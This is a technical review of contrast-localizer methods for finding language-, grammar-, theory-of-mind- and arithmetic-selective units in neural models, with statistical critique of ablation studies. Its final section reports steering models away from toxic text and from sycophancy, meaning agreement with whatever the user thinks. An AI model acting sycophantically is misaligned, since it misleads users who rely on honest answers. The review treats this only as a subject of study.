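Two scores that use the full distributions can still disagree. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* compared several measures of distance between distributions on the same recordings. Three measures that ignore the scale of the activations selected nearly the same neurons as the original score, with Jaccard overlaps of 0.92 to 0.99. Two that depend on scale had overlaps of 0.47 and 0.58, because they ranked the neurons with the largest variance first. The invented units A and C show the same effect, since A leads by raw difference but C leads once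 the score accounts for variability.

### Why a top-1% rule always finds something

After scoring the units, a researcher has to decide which ones to call selective. Many studies use a *top-k rule*, which selects the k highest-scoring units whatever their scores are, and set k as a fixed percentage of the units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* keeps the 1% of units with the highest t-values and repeats its main analyses with 0.5% and 5%.

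Suppose a researcher randomly splits a set of sentences in half and uses one half as the target and the other as the baseline. The halves have no systematic difference, but in a model with 32 blocks of 4,096 units each, a top-1% rule still returns 1,310 units. Their scores might look convincing, because the highest 1% of t values produced by chance alone are above about 2.3.

*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) selects the top 5% of neurons in each module by t value for grammatical versus ungrammatical sentences, and describes them as responding "significantly and reliably" to the grammatical ones. That may well be true, but their rank does not establish it, because by chance alone the top 5% would all have t values above about 1.6, the usual threshold for a one-sided significance test.

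Selecting a fixed percentage of units also hides how the number of strongly selective units changes with the baseline. A loose baseline might leave thousands of them and a closely matched one might leave none, but the top 1% contains the same number of units in both cases.

Some studies add a significance test, which may select no units at all. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) keeps only units with a significant difference, up to a limit of the top 1%. It also draws a control set of the same size from the units without a significant difference. *TopoLM* (2024), which studies a language model whose units have positions in space, groups neighbouring selective units into clusters. It stops adding units when they no longer pass a significance threshold corrected for the number of tests.

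Balogh used fixed thresholds for the repeated-word heads. A head's ratio had to exceed 3, it had to miss fewer than 10% of repetitions, and its average attention to a repeated word had to exceed 0.05. Four heads in GPT-2 small passed, and none did in a version of the model with random weights. A top-5% rule would have returned seven heads from either model. The ratio cutoff of 3 is arbitrary, but the fourth-highest ratio was 51 and the fifth was 2.7, so any cutoff between those values would have selected the same four heads.

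Selecting the highest-scoring units also inflates their scores. These units rank highest partly because they happen to suit the items used for selection, so their scores tend to fall on new items. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured this drop for neurons that seemed selective for a single concept, such as Paris, using d′, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. In a representative model, d′ fell from about 6 on the selection items to about 2 on new items. For several concepts, the score on new items was lower than the score for a made-up concept.

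### English and Chinese neurons in 17 models

Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to check whether reported similarities between language models and brains remain when the measurement changes. They tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English, using 44 pairs of sentences with the same meaning.

They first ranked neurons by *gradient × activation*, which estimates how much a neuron matters to a prediction by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the model's prediction error changes with that activation. They then set the highest-ranked neurons for each language to zero and measured the error on held-out sentences. Zeroing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but zeroing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese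 in only five. From this result alone, a researcher could conclude that models have localized Chinese neurons but usually lack localized English ones.

Wu and colleagues then ranked the neurons in nine of the models by how much their activations differed between the languages. With this score, the Chinese and English neurons each passed the test in seven of the nine models.

The equal counts mean that the asymmetry disappeared, although Wu and colleagues say that it "flips". The change may also be smaller than it looks from comparing 5 out of 17 with 7 out of 9. If all five models with significant English results were among the nine, the English count rose only from five to seven. The Chinese count fell from nine to seven. With 12 held-back sentences per language, such small shifts could depend on a few borderline results. The evidence still undermines a general claim that Chinese is localized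 and English is not, but it doesn't undermine the weaker claim that most of the models contain some neurons that matter more for one language than for the other.

The two rankings can differ because high activity does not guarantee an effect on the output, and the gradient helps estimate that effect. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared eight scores on a million prompts while searching for groups of neurons behind particular behaviours. Every score that used gradients did substantially better than the three that used activations alone.

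A score can also build in an assumption about the shape of a neuron's response. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the size of a number, the top neurons' activity steadily rose or fell as the numbers grew. They then used a score that also allows for curved responses, and found neurons in every model that respond most to numbers in the middle of the range. One in Llama-3.1-8B peaks near 18. Its activity is low for both small and large numbers, so a contrast between the two could miss it, but a contrast between 18 and either extreme would find it.

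## What does comparing sentences with scrambled or meaningless text pick out?

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain with a *localizer*, which compares brain activity during two fixed sets of stimuli and selects the regions where it differs. In the standard language localizer, people read sentences and strings of non-words in a scanner. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave the same stimuli to language models to test whether they also have units that specialize in language. The units selected this way may respond to any of the differences between a sentence and a string of non-words.

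### The language localizer

One of the sentences is "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy", and one of the non-word strings begins "ot momp vo detlerence frot mogs". The procedure has four steps:

1. The model processes 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words.
2. For each of them, the researchers record every unit (a coordinate of a block's output) at the final token.
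3. They compute Welch's t for each unit, with sentences as the target condition and non-words as the baseline.
4. They keep the 1% of units with the highest positive t. The number ranges from 368 in Gemma-2B to 2,048 in LLaMA-2-13B.

AlKhamissi and colleagues mapped these units in 18 models and tested language ability in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters.

The units are not independent. Each block's output is the residual stream at that depth, so a coordinate probably keeps much of its value from one block to the next. The same coordinate can therefore enter the list at many depths, and 2,048 units may come from far fewer coordinates.

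### Twelve words or twelve tokens

The two sets of stimuli have the same number of words, but a model processes tokens. Tokenizers usually keep a common word whole and split an unfamiliar one, so twelve non-words take up many more tokens than twelve ordinary words. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore cut off every stimulus after twelve tokens. Since a word takes at least one token, both sets end up equally long, and no unit can score well just because one kind of text is longer.

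The cut removes more of the non-word strings than of the sentences, though. If a non-word takes 2.5 tokens on average, the model sees fewer than five of the twelve non-words, but most or all of each sentence. Only the final token counts toward the score. In a sentence, that token is usually a whole word at or near the end, but in a non-word string it will often be a fragment from the middle of a non-word. A unit that distinguishes whole words from fragments could therefore get a high t-value without being sensitive to grammar or meaning.

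### What differs between sentences and non-words

The conditions differ in at least five properties, including tokenization. The table shows which of these properties each kind of text shares with ordinary sentences. The last two rows are expectations about typical text, not measurements of these stimuli.

| Property | Sentences | Scrambled words | Jabberwocky | Non-words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
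| Known content words | yes | yes | no | no |
| Grammatical order | yes | no | yes | no |
| Meaning of the whole | yes | little | little | no |
| Predictable next token | most | less | less | least |
| Words mostly whole | yes | yes | no | no |

The difference between sentences and non-words mixes all five properties together. In the factorial decomposition, it equals l + g + i, and l includes tokenization because the non-words are also the ones the tokenizer splits.

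With scrambled words as the baseline, tokenization mostly drops out along with known words. With jabberwocky, both remain.

None of the three baselines controls for predictability. A model can predict the next word of an ordinary sentence better than that of a shuffled list, a jabberwocky sentence or a string of non-words. A unit whose activity rises when the model is confident about the next token would therefore pass all three contrasts, even in combination, although "confidence" would describe it better than "language".

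### Responses to all four kinds of text

After selecting the units, AlKhamissi and colleagues recorded how the units responded to new stimuli of all four kinds. The brain's language areas respond most strongly to sentences, less to scrambled words and jabberwocky, and least to non-words. The selected units, averaged over ten models, showed a similar pattern, but randomly chosen units did not.

The researchers picked units that responded more to sentences than to non-words, so finding the same difference in new items mainly confirms that the selection is reliable. The scrambled-word and jabberwocky conditions are more informative. If both produce more activity than non-words, the selected units as a whole respond to real words without grammar and to grammar without real content words, so the localizer has not isolated the response to either words or grammar.

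It is harder to say what any single unit does. In the previous section's invented example, unit A responds mostly to real words and unit B mostly to grammar. Their average activity is 9.5 on sentences, 6 on scrambled words, 5.5 on jabberwocky and 2 on non-words. This looks like the profile of a language network that combines words with grammar, but neither unit has that profile. Brain imaging has the same problem because each measurement pools many neurons. Similar averages in the model and the brain are therefore weak evidence that individual units and individual neurons work alike.

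The non-words in this test also differ from those in the localizer. The researchers made them by scrambling jabberwocky sentences, which keep real function words. For example, five of the twelve words in "was during cusarist fick prell pront the pome villpa and wornetist she" are ordinary English words. Since jabberwocky and non-words contain the same kinds of words, comparing them is a fairly clean test of word order. But the test doesn't measure the full effect of removing all known words, which the localizer does measure.

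AlKhamissi and colleagues then tested the selected units on arithmetic equations, C++ code and random sequences of characters, all with the same number of tokens as the other stimuli. The units responded more to natural language than to any of these. Equations and code follow strict rules, so the units are not simply responding to orderly text. The result also counts somewhat against the confidence explanation, because code is often easy to predict, although perhaps not from only a few tokens. It does not help separate the effects of words, syntax and meaning, because equations and code contain no ordinary English sentences.

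### What happens when the units are removed

To test whether the selected units affect behaviour, AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated them and compared the damage with that from an equal number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model. They used three benchmarks. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, and GLUE tests broader language understanding. With 1% of units ablated, the average scores over the ten models were:

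| Benchmark | Intact model | Without language units | Without random units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SyntaxGym | 80.8 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP | 82.7 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE | 56.5 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

BLiMP tests whether a model can tell which of two sentences is grammatical, so guessing would score 50%. Several models scored close to that without their language units. The damage is just as obvious in the text they generate. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally continues with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still does without 1% of its other units. Without its language units, it repeats the word "fool".

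Much smaller ablations also hurt performance. Removing 0.125% of units lowered the average score on the three benchmarks from 73.3 to 61.0, while removing random units lowered it only to 73.0. The effect varied widely between models. Gemma-2B lost 24 points when 0.125% of its units were removed, which is only 46 units, while LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less than 2 points from the same percentage.

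These results show that the units matter, but not that they matter only for language. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs, which is strong evidence that those areas are specialized. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not show this for models, because a model that cannot understand sentences fails every task posed in words. Among the GLUE tasks, performance fell far more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and recognizing its sentiment than on two tasks that require inference. The researchers suggest that the inference tasks rely more on other units, but scores on those tasks may also have had less room to fall.

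A further test used the units to predict brain recordings from people who were reading. Very small sets of language units predicted the recordings better than random sets of the same size. This advantage held for sets of up to 0.06% of units in one dataset and 0.25% in the other. At 1%, the size used in the table above, the difference was not significant in either dataset, presumably because a large random sample contains most of the same information.

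### Could the selected units be outliers?

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer another explanation for the damage. Transformers contain a few outlier units whose activations are up to 20 times as large as those of others in the same layer. Models depend on these units so much that storing their values less precisely can ruin performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on differences in activation tends to select these units because their activations are large, and that setting them to zero would cripple the model even if they had nothing to do with language. They do not test this explanation.

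The point about selection is weaker than it sounds, because Welch's t does not depend on the scale of a unit's activations. Multiplying them by 20 multiplies both the difference in means and its standard error by 20, so t stays the same.

An outlier unit can still get a high t-value if its activity differs slightly but consistently between the conditions. Suppose a unit averages 60 on sentences and 58 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 2 in each. With 240 items per condition, t is about 11. The localizer selects this unit for a difference of 2, but zero ablation changes its activity by about 60. Most of the damage would then come from losing the 58 that both conditions share, which the contrast subtracted out.

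Results from Gemma-2B give some reason to take this seriously. Ablating a random 0.5% of its units lowered the score by less than 1 point, but ablating a random 1% lowered it by more than 9. This jump would make sense if one of the random samples happened to include a few critical units. If so, the localizer missed some critical units, because the researchers drew these samples from outside the language-selective set. We can't tell from these figures whether ablating the 46 most selective units has an effect because they play a similar role or because they are involved in language.

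*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* includes a control that bears on the objection, although the study does not discuss Hanna and colleagues' paper. The researchers took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and selected the top 1% of units by Welch's t separately from two halves of the data. If some units ranked high in any comparison, both selections would include them. The selections shared 1.03% of their units, about what chance would produce. When the researchers compared grammatical sentences with ones that really were ungrammatical, the selections shared between 63% and 95%, depending on the grammatical phenomenon.

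So the outliers that Welch's t picks out depend on the contrast. The control cannot rule out an outlier that really shifts between conditions, like the one in the example, because false labels would remove that shift too. It also doesn't directly test the contrast between sentences and non-words, which differ far more than a sentence and its ungrammatical version. A more direct test would set each selected unit to its own average on non-words. In the example, this would remove the difference of 2 and keep the average of 58.

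### Grammatical against ungrammatical sentences

The syntactic-agreement study used a much narrower baseline than non-words. It drew mainly on BLiMP, which has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical, as in "these cats sleep" and "these cats sleeps".

Using an ungrammatical version of the same sentence as the baseline removes nearly everything that the language localizer leaves in. Both sentences consist of known words in much the same order, with the same topic and length and most of the same tokens. The comparison therefore excludes units that respond to English text in general, and even units that do the same grammatical work on both sentences, such as finding the subject of the verb. The remaining units respond to the violation, to the altered word itself, or to the lower predictability of the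 ungrammatical version.

For each phenomenon, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* used half the pairs to select the top 1% of units, set those units to zero, and tested the model on the other half. Across seven models, accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. Much of this effect came from Gemma, which fell by 20.91 points, and Mistral, which fell by 12.72. The other five models averaged 3.9, and DeepSeek lost only 0.76. When the top 5% of units were set to zero, accuracy fell by 15.17 points, compared with 12.72 for random units, so most of the drop no longer depended on which units were selected.

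The researchers repeated the experiment, replacing activations with an average instead of zero. Ablating the selected units then lowered performance by 7.88 points and ablating random units lowered it by 5.82, a much smaller gap than before. This does little to test the outlier objection. By the study's description, the average runs over all units in all layers, and in five of the seven models it was almost exactly zero. The two kinds of ablation were therefore nearly the same in those models, and their effects had correlations of 0.988 or higher. Either one would shift an outlier with a typical value of 60 by about the same amount. The extra damage from random units presumably comes from the other two models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma.

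Two of the seven models, GPT-2 XL and Mistral-7B-v0.3, also appear in the language-network study, which makes a rough comparison possible on BLiMP:

| Model | Drop without sentence-selective units | Drop without grammar-selective units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 21.6 | 12.7 |

Disabling units selected with non-words as the baseline harmed grammatical judgments roughly twice as much as disabling units selected for those judgments. The two experiments differ in their details, but the comparison suggests that the size of the damage may not be a good measure of selectivity. Units that respond to sentences in general may support many of the processes that a grammatical judgment needs, and they may also include more outliers.

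The narrower baseline also reveals distinctions within grammar. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, and the most general unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. Three kinds of agreement shared more units with each other than with other grammatical phenomena: agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun, and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the word it refers to. Phenomena from different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, while agreement shared only 6% to 8% with other grammatical phenomena. Two tests of determiner-noun agreement shared 86% of their units, even though one changes the noun to create the error and the other changes the determiner. This is good evidence that the units respond to the mismatch and not just to a particular altered word.

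Predictability is harder to rule out. As a control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, changing the meaning but keeping the sentence grammatical. The units that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones had a 13.33% overlap with the agreement units. The researchers take this as a sign that the agreement units are primarily syntactic, because different kinds of agreement overlap more. But 13.33% is close to the low end of the range for different kinds of agreement, and it is higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Swapping in a random noun often makes a sentence odd, so some of these units may respond to anything unexpected, even if it is grammatical.

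Evidence from other languages favours a grammatical explanation for at least part of the set. In Gemma, agreement phenomena in Russian and English shared about 10% of their units, roughly twice the overlap between Russian agreement and other English phenomena. Particular words cannot explain this overlap, because Russian and English use different scripts and so share few tokens. The corresponding figure for Chinese and English was only 2.2%.

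### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues also searched for a language network, using corrupted prompts instead of meaningless text. They distinguished *formal* competence, which is getting the form of language right, from *functional* competence, which is using language to reason, recall facts or keep track of a situation. If models resemble the brain in this respect, formal tasks should share a mechanism that functional tasks do not use.

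They chose five tasks of each kind. The formal tasks were:

- making a verb agree with its subject
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun
- choosing between "never" and "ever"
- naming the category of a thing, such as "flower" for roses
- forming the plural of an invented word

The functional tasks were:

- working out which of two people receives an object
- remembering which box holds an item
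- recalling the colour of an object
- completing a date range with a later year
- naming a country's capital

Hanna and colleagues studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they used clean and corrupted prompts, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", to estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the answer. They then kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. These circuits contained between about 0.7% and 3% of all connections on average.

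They compared the circuits in two ways. One was Jaccard overlap. The other was *cross-task faithfulness*, which measures how much of the performance on one task the circuit for another task preserves. The medians were:

| Pair of tasks | Jaccard overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

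Random circuits of these sizes would overlap by less than 0.02, so the tasks do share connections. But formal tasks share only slightly more with each other than with functional tasks. Many of the shared connections are between MLP layers at all depths, and every circuit includes every MLP layer. To check whether the overlap exists only because the functional tasks are worded in English, the researchers added arithmetic in pure symbols and a task of repeating random tokens. These overlapped with the formal tasks by 0.09 on average, almost as much as the functional tasks did.

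Formal circuits do, however, perform other formal tasks better than functional ones, and grouping the tasks by this cross-task faithfulness separates the two kinds. The separation was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or individual neurons instead of connections. Still, the median faithfulness of one formal circuit on another formal task was 0.11, so it typically recovers only about a ninth of the performance. Hanna and colleagues conclude that a single formal network "remains elusive", but that formal tasks may share some mechanisms.

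This contradicts the language-network study less than it seems to, because the baselines differ. The corrupted prompts for all ten tasks are well-formed text, so a component that processes every English sentence in the same way could be missing from all ten circuits, even though comparing sentences with non-words would pick it out. Low overlap between the circuits is therefore evidence against a shared mechanism for the specific choices that formal tasks require, such as singular or plural, but not against a shared set of components that distinguish English from gibberish.

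### Scrambled letters in a vision model

The language-network study reports average responses to scrambled text, but not how the ranking of units changes when scrambled text replaces sentences as the target. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind for attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP is easily misled by writing in an image, and may classify a picture of a cat as a goose if the word "Goose" appears on it.

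To find the heads responsible, Liu and colleagues added a strip of text along one edge of each image. They scored every head from 0 to 1, based on how strongly the parts with text drive it compared with the rest of the image. A head with a high score appears to read words. To check this, they kept the strip the same size and changed its contents.

Scrambled glyphs, which look like writing but spell nothing, produced nearly the same ranking of heads as real words. The rank correlation was 0.978 in ViT-B/16, a smaller version of CLIP's image encoder, and 0.794 in the larger ViT-H/14. So the heads mostly respond to the visual form of writing, whether or not it can be read.

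The researchers also suppressed each head alone and measured how much this helped the model recognize the object despite misleading text. The table gives the rank correlation between this causal effect and the scores from each kind of strip.

| Content of the strip | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real words | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| Scrambled glyphs | 0.622 | 0.385 |
| Texture | 0.37 | at most 0.175 |
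| Solid colour or blank | about 0.55 | at most 0.175 |

Scrambled glyphs identified the important heads at least as well as real words did. Strips without writing were poor predictors in ViT-H/14, so the high-scoring heads there seem to be specific to writing. But in ViT-B/16 a blank strip worked almost as well as real words, which suggests that many of its supposed text heads respond to the border of an image, whatever the border contains.

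The heads are still useful for defending against misleading text. When Liu and colleagues suppressed the selected heads, average accuracy on one set of attack images rose from 55.1% to 70.8% over five versions of CLIP. But the heads have to be described as detecting writing rather than reading words, and in the smaller model perhaps as attending to borders. A researcher could check the language localizer in a similar way by ranking units once by sentences minus non-words and once by scrambled words minus non-words. If the two rankings nearly matched, known words or their tokenization would explain the selected units better than syntax or sentence meaning.

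## Does a closely matched control locate components better than a loose one?

Sentences differ from strings of non-words in so many ways that a unit can pass the language localizer without responding to grammar or meaning. A *matched* control is meant to prevent this by sharing every property of the target inputs except the one under study. Matching clearly helps when it cancels out a conspicuous property that all the target inputs share, such as a question format. Beyond that, the available studies don't show that tighter controls reliably yield better components, partly because a very tight control can also cancel out some of the function being localized.

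### Two ways for a control to fail

A control can differ from the target inputs in several properties, each of which may bring in unrelated components:

| Property that differs | What the contrast may select |
| --- | --- |
| Length | components whose activity changes with the amount of text |
| Format | components that detect a question, a list or lettered answers |
| Vocabulary | components that respond to particular words, names or digits |
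| Topic | components that respond to people, money or places |
| Difficulty | components whose activity rises on any hard input |
| Position | components that respond to where a word stands |

The *FAQ* on localizers from EvLab, a neuroscience laboratory at MIT, calls it "non-trivial" to find a contrast that targets "all and only" the regions behind a process. With a loose control, the contrast also picks out regions that serve other processes, while an overly tight control makes it miss some of the relevant regions.

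Suppose a researcher is looking for the units a model uses to work out what someone wrongly believes. Unit X responds to any mention of people, unit Y keeps an outdated description separate from the current facts, and unit Z represents what a particular person thinks. A story about a false belief activates all three. If the control is a description of a landscape, which activates none of them, the contrast selects all three, including X, which has nothing to do with beliefs. If the control is a story about a person holding an outdated photograph, it also activates X and Y, so the contrast selects only Z. But the model may need Y to work out the false belief, in which case the closely matched control excludes part of the mechanism.

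### Belief stories and sums

Psychologists use a similar pair of stories to study *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. In a *false-belief* story, Jenny puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes outside, Alan moves it to the fridge, and the question is where Jenny expects to find it. In a *false-photograph* story, someone photographs an apple on a tree, the wind blows the apple down before the film is developed, and the question is where the photograph shows the apple. Both stories involve an outdated representation, but only in the first is it a person's belief.

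*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used these stories to extend the localizer method that AlKhamissi and colleagues had applied to language. It tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had 3 billion to 90 billion parameters.

Their theory-of-mind localizer compared 10 false-belief stories with 10 false-photograph stories. A second localizer compared 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones. The hard sums added or subtracted numbers between 100 and 200, and the easy ones used numbers between 1 and 20. The hard-versus-easy contrast comes from research on the brain's *multiple-demand network*, a set of regions that become more active as tasks of many kinds get harder.

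For each unit, Jamaa and colleagues averaged activity over all tokens in a prompt and computed Welch's t. They set the top 1% of units to zero and measured the change in accuracy. For comparison, they did the same with the bottom 1% and with 15 random selections of the same size. They tested theory of mind on three collections of false-belief questions (ToMi, OpenToM and FanToM). For mathematics, they used the text-only MATH and two benchmarks with images, MathVista and MMStar.

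Removing the top units did not reliably do more damage than removing the bottom units or random ones. On MATH, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing the top or random units. Removing the arithmetic localizer's units also hurt performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing the theory-of-mind localizer's units.

### Why the localizers may have failed

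The result for the bottom units is less surprising than it looks because Jamaa and colleagues chose the units with the lowest t-values, not those with values near zero. They describe these units as the least active, but a unit with a strongly negative t is more active on easy sums than on hard ones, so it is selective in the opposite direction. If its activity is negative, hard sums may even move it further from zero than easy ones do. Random units are therefore a better comparison, but the top units did not reliably do more damage than those either.

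Ten stories per condition is also a very small sample. Suppose a unit's average activity differs by half a standard deviation between the two kinds of story, and a researcher selects units whose t-statistic passes a threshold that only 1% of unresponsive units would pass by chance. The unit has about a 10% chance of being selected with 10 stories of each kind, compared with about 88% with 100. Many of the selected theory-of-mind units could therefore be noise. Too few stimuli is a less likely explanation for the arithmetic result, because that localizer had 100 sums per condition.

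Selecting units reliably also does not guarantee that removing them will have a large effect. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* found no significant relationship between how reproducibly units were selected for a grammatical phenomenon and how much damage removing them did.

The tests included few models, so they could have missed a modest advantage for the top units. With five vision-language models, the average difference between two ablations must exceed 1.24 standard deviations of the differences to be significant at the 5% level. With 11 language models, it must exceed 0.67 standard deviations.

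There are also good reasons to doubt the contrasts themselves. In *False belief vs. false photographs*, Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011) gave 15 people 24 stories of each kind. The participants read the sentences in the photograph stories more slowly, and they answered questions about those stories more slowly and less accurately. On the original, widely used set of stories, they answered 85% of the photograph questions and 91% of the belief questions correctly. The photograph stories also had fewer clauses, with an average of 3.5, compared with 4.3 in the belief stories.

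Questions about what the photograph showed were the hardest, and people with a larger working memory answered them more accurately. The right temporoparietal junction, a brain region often associated with theory of mind, becomes less active as working memory load rises. Callejas and colleagues therefore argue that the region may look selective for beliefs because the photograph stories suppress its activity. Language models may not find the same questions hard, but a researcher can check by comparing a model's accuracy on the belief stories and the photograph stories.

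A control with the same difficulty could still be too close to the target. *Testing the domain-specificity of belief reasoning* describes 11 patients with brain lesions who did a false-belief test and a carefully matched false-photograph test. Each patient either did well on both tests or was impaired on both. This suggests that the two tests depend on some of the same processes, which subtracting one test from the other would remove. The evidence is indirect, though, because a lesion can damage several functions at once.

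The arithmetic contrast is too tight in one respect and too loose in another. Hard and easy sums both require the model to recognize the operation and carry it out, so the contrast can miss units that do this equally for both. But the sums also differ in the size of their numbers, so the contrast can select units that respond to number size. A unit like the neuron that Wu and colleagues found, which peaks near 18, would probably end up in the bottom set because it responds more to the numbers in the easy sums. The contrast also covers little of what MATH tests, which includes geometry, algebra and probability. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks to the localizer.

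*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) uses a much looser arithmetic contrast on a model whose units have positions in a simulated sheet of brain tissue. The target condition is multi-step arithmetic problems, and the control is narrative questions that need little calculation. The two conditions therefore differ in basic operations, digits, and topic. The selected units had a d′ of 0.54, compared with 0.15 for units selected with a theory-of-mind contrast and 1.39 for those selected with a language contrast.

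All three differences were highly significant, but they varied widely in size. If activity follows a normal distribution, a unit with a d′ of 0.15 is more active on a random target input than on a random control input only about 54% of the time, compared with about 84% for a d′ of 1.39. A theory-of-mind contrast can therefore produce a statistically convincing set of units that barely distinguish the two conditions.

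Zero ablation may have obscured some differences between the top and random units, because it also removes activity that the target and control conditions share. But this can't be the whole explanation, since zero-ablating units from the language localizer and the grammatical contrasts did more damage than zero-ablating random units.

Alternatively, these models may have no small set of units for theory of mind. The function might be spread over many coordinates of the residual stream, or be easier to find inside the blocks, where Jamaa and colleagues recommend looking next. The harm that the arithmetic units did to theory of mind does not settle whether such a set exists. If the arithmetic units resembled the multiple-demand network, they should matter for many difficult tasks, including belief questions. But they should also matter more than random units for mathematics, which Jamaa and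 colleagues did not reliably find.

### A larger set of theory-of-mind stories

*On Emergent Social World Models* describes a larger test of theory-of-mind localizers, with 1,400 stimuli and ablations in 20 models. The researchers had GPT-5 write 100 new stories for each condition, based on material from brain-imaging studies. They evaluated each model only on benchmarks where it performed above chance.

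They also chose units differently, ranking significant units by the absolute value of t, so units with strongly negative values could qualify. Their comparison units had t-values near zero and so represent unselective units better than Jamaa and colleagues' bottom set does.

On average over models and localizers, removing the selected units reduced performance on theory of mind and on *pragmatics*, which includes understanding irony and other implied meanings. Removing unselective comparison units did slightly less damage. For theory of mind, the estimated total effect of removing the selected units was 0.25, which was 0.06 more than for the comparison units. If these coefficients are in log-odds, as is usual for this type of regression, they correspond to about 5 and 1 percentage points for a model with 70% accuracy. Removing the comparison units therefore did roughly three-quarters as much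 damage as removing the selected ones. A difference this small would be hard to detect in 11 models, so the result is compatible with Jamaa and colleagues' null result.

The four sets of stories allow a rough comparison of tight and loose controls, because two sets pair each target item with its own control and the other two use unpaired stories. In one pair from the *GameBeliefs* set, both items describe the same game between Nora and Ben, but the target question is about what Ben believes and the control question is about how much money he will have.

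| Localizer | Control items | More damage than comparison units? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GameBeliefs | paired | yes |
| MoralIntent | paired | no |
| LatentBeliefs | unpaired | yes |
| CommunicativeIntent | unpaired | no |

One paired and one unpaired localizer worked, so pairing does not predict success here. Four localizers are too few for a general conclusion, especially since they also test different aspects of theory of mind.

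Close matching did not guarantee specificity either. GameBeliefs was the only localizer that failed the test of whether removing its units leaves general language ability intact. Removing the units identified with GameBeliefs or LatentBeliefs also affected *entity tracking*, the ability to follow where things are and how they change, about as much as it affected theory of mind. The researchers suggest that theory of mind may depend on entity tracking. If so, a control that matched the stories perfectly for entity tracking could exclude some of the units whose removal affected theory of mind.

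### Changing only the control prompts

Comparing different localizers changes the target inputs as well as the controls. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test on Gemma-2-2B, which kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the control prompts. The components it located were features from *sparse autoencoders*, rather than heads or neurons. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that re-express an activation vector as a longer list of values, most of them zero.

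They scored the connections between features, called *edges*, by how much more often each occurred on target prompts than on control prompts. They then used the selected features to build vectors for steering the model away from toxic text or *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks.

The original control prompts came from the same source as the target prompts. Saadatinia and colleagues compared them with a new sample from the same domain and with two collections of ordinary text, WikiText-103 and OpenWebText. As a reference point, they also randomly redrew both the target and the control prompts. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the selected edges and the original ones, and the reduction in the unwanted behaviour.

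| Control prompts | Toxicity: edge overlap | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: edge overlap | Sycophancy: reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.000 | 0.167 | 1.000 | 0.070 |
| Same domain, new sample | 0.818 | 0.191 | 0.200 | 0.014 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.364 | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| OpenWebText | 0.071 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and controls redrawn | 0.429 | 0.175 | 0.224 | 0.073 |

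For toxicity, the loosest control selected almost entirely different edges but kept about 70% of the steering effect. The steering vectors were still fairly similar to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.60 (1 would mean the same direction). Saadatinia and colleagues suggest that the vectors are more stable than the edges because they average over many features.

For sycophancy, both collections of ordinary text failed completely as controls. The target prompts were all multiple-choice questions, so their format was probably what most consistently set them apart from ordinary text. The method therefore couldn't distinguish features for sycophancy from features for multiple choice. The toxic prompts didn't share a comparable format, so a loose control could still isolate something useful.

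The selection is noisy even when the type of control stays the same. Redrawing the toxicity prompts reduced the edge overlap to 0.429, not much higher than the 0.364 for WikiText-103. Only the drop to 0.071 with OpenWebText clearly exceeds what a new sample can produce.

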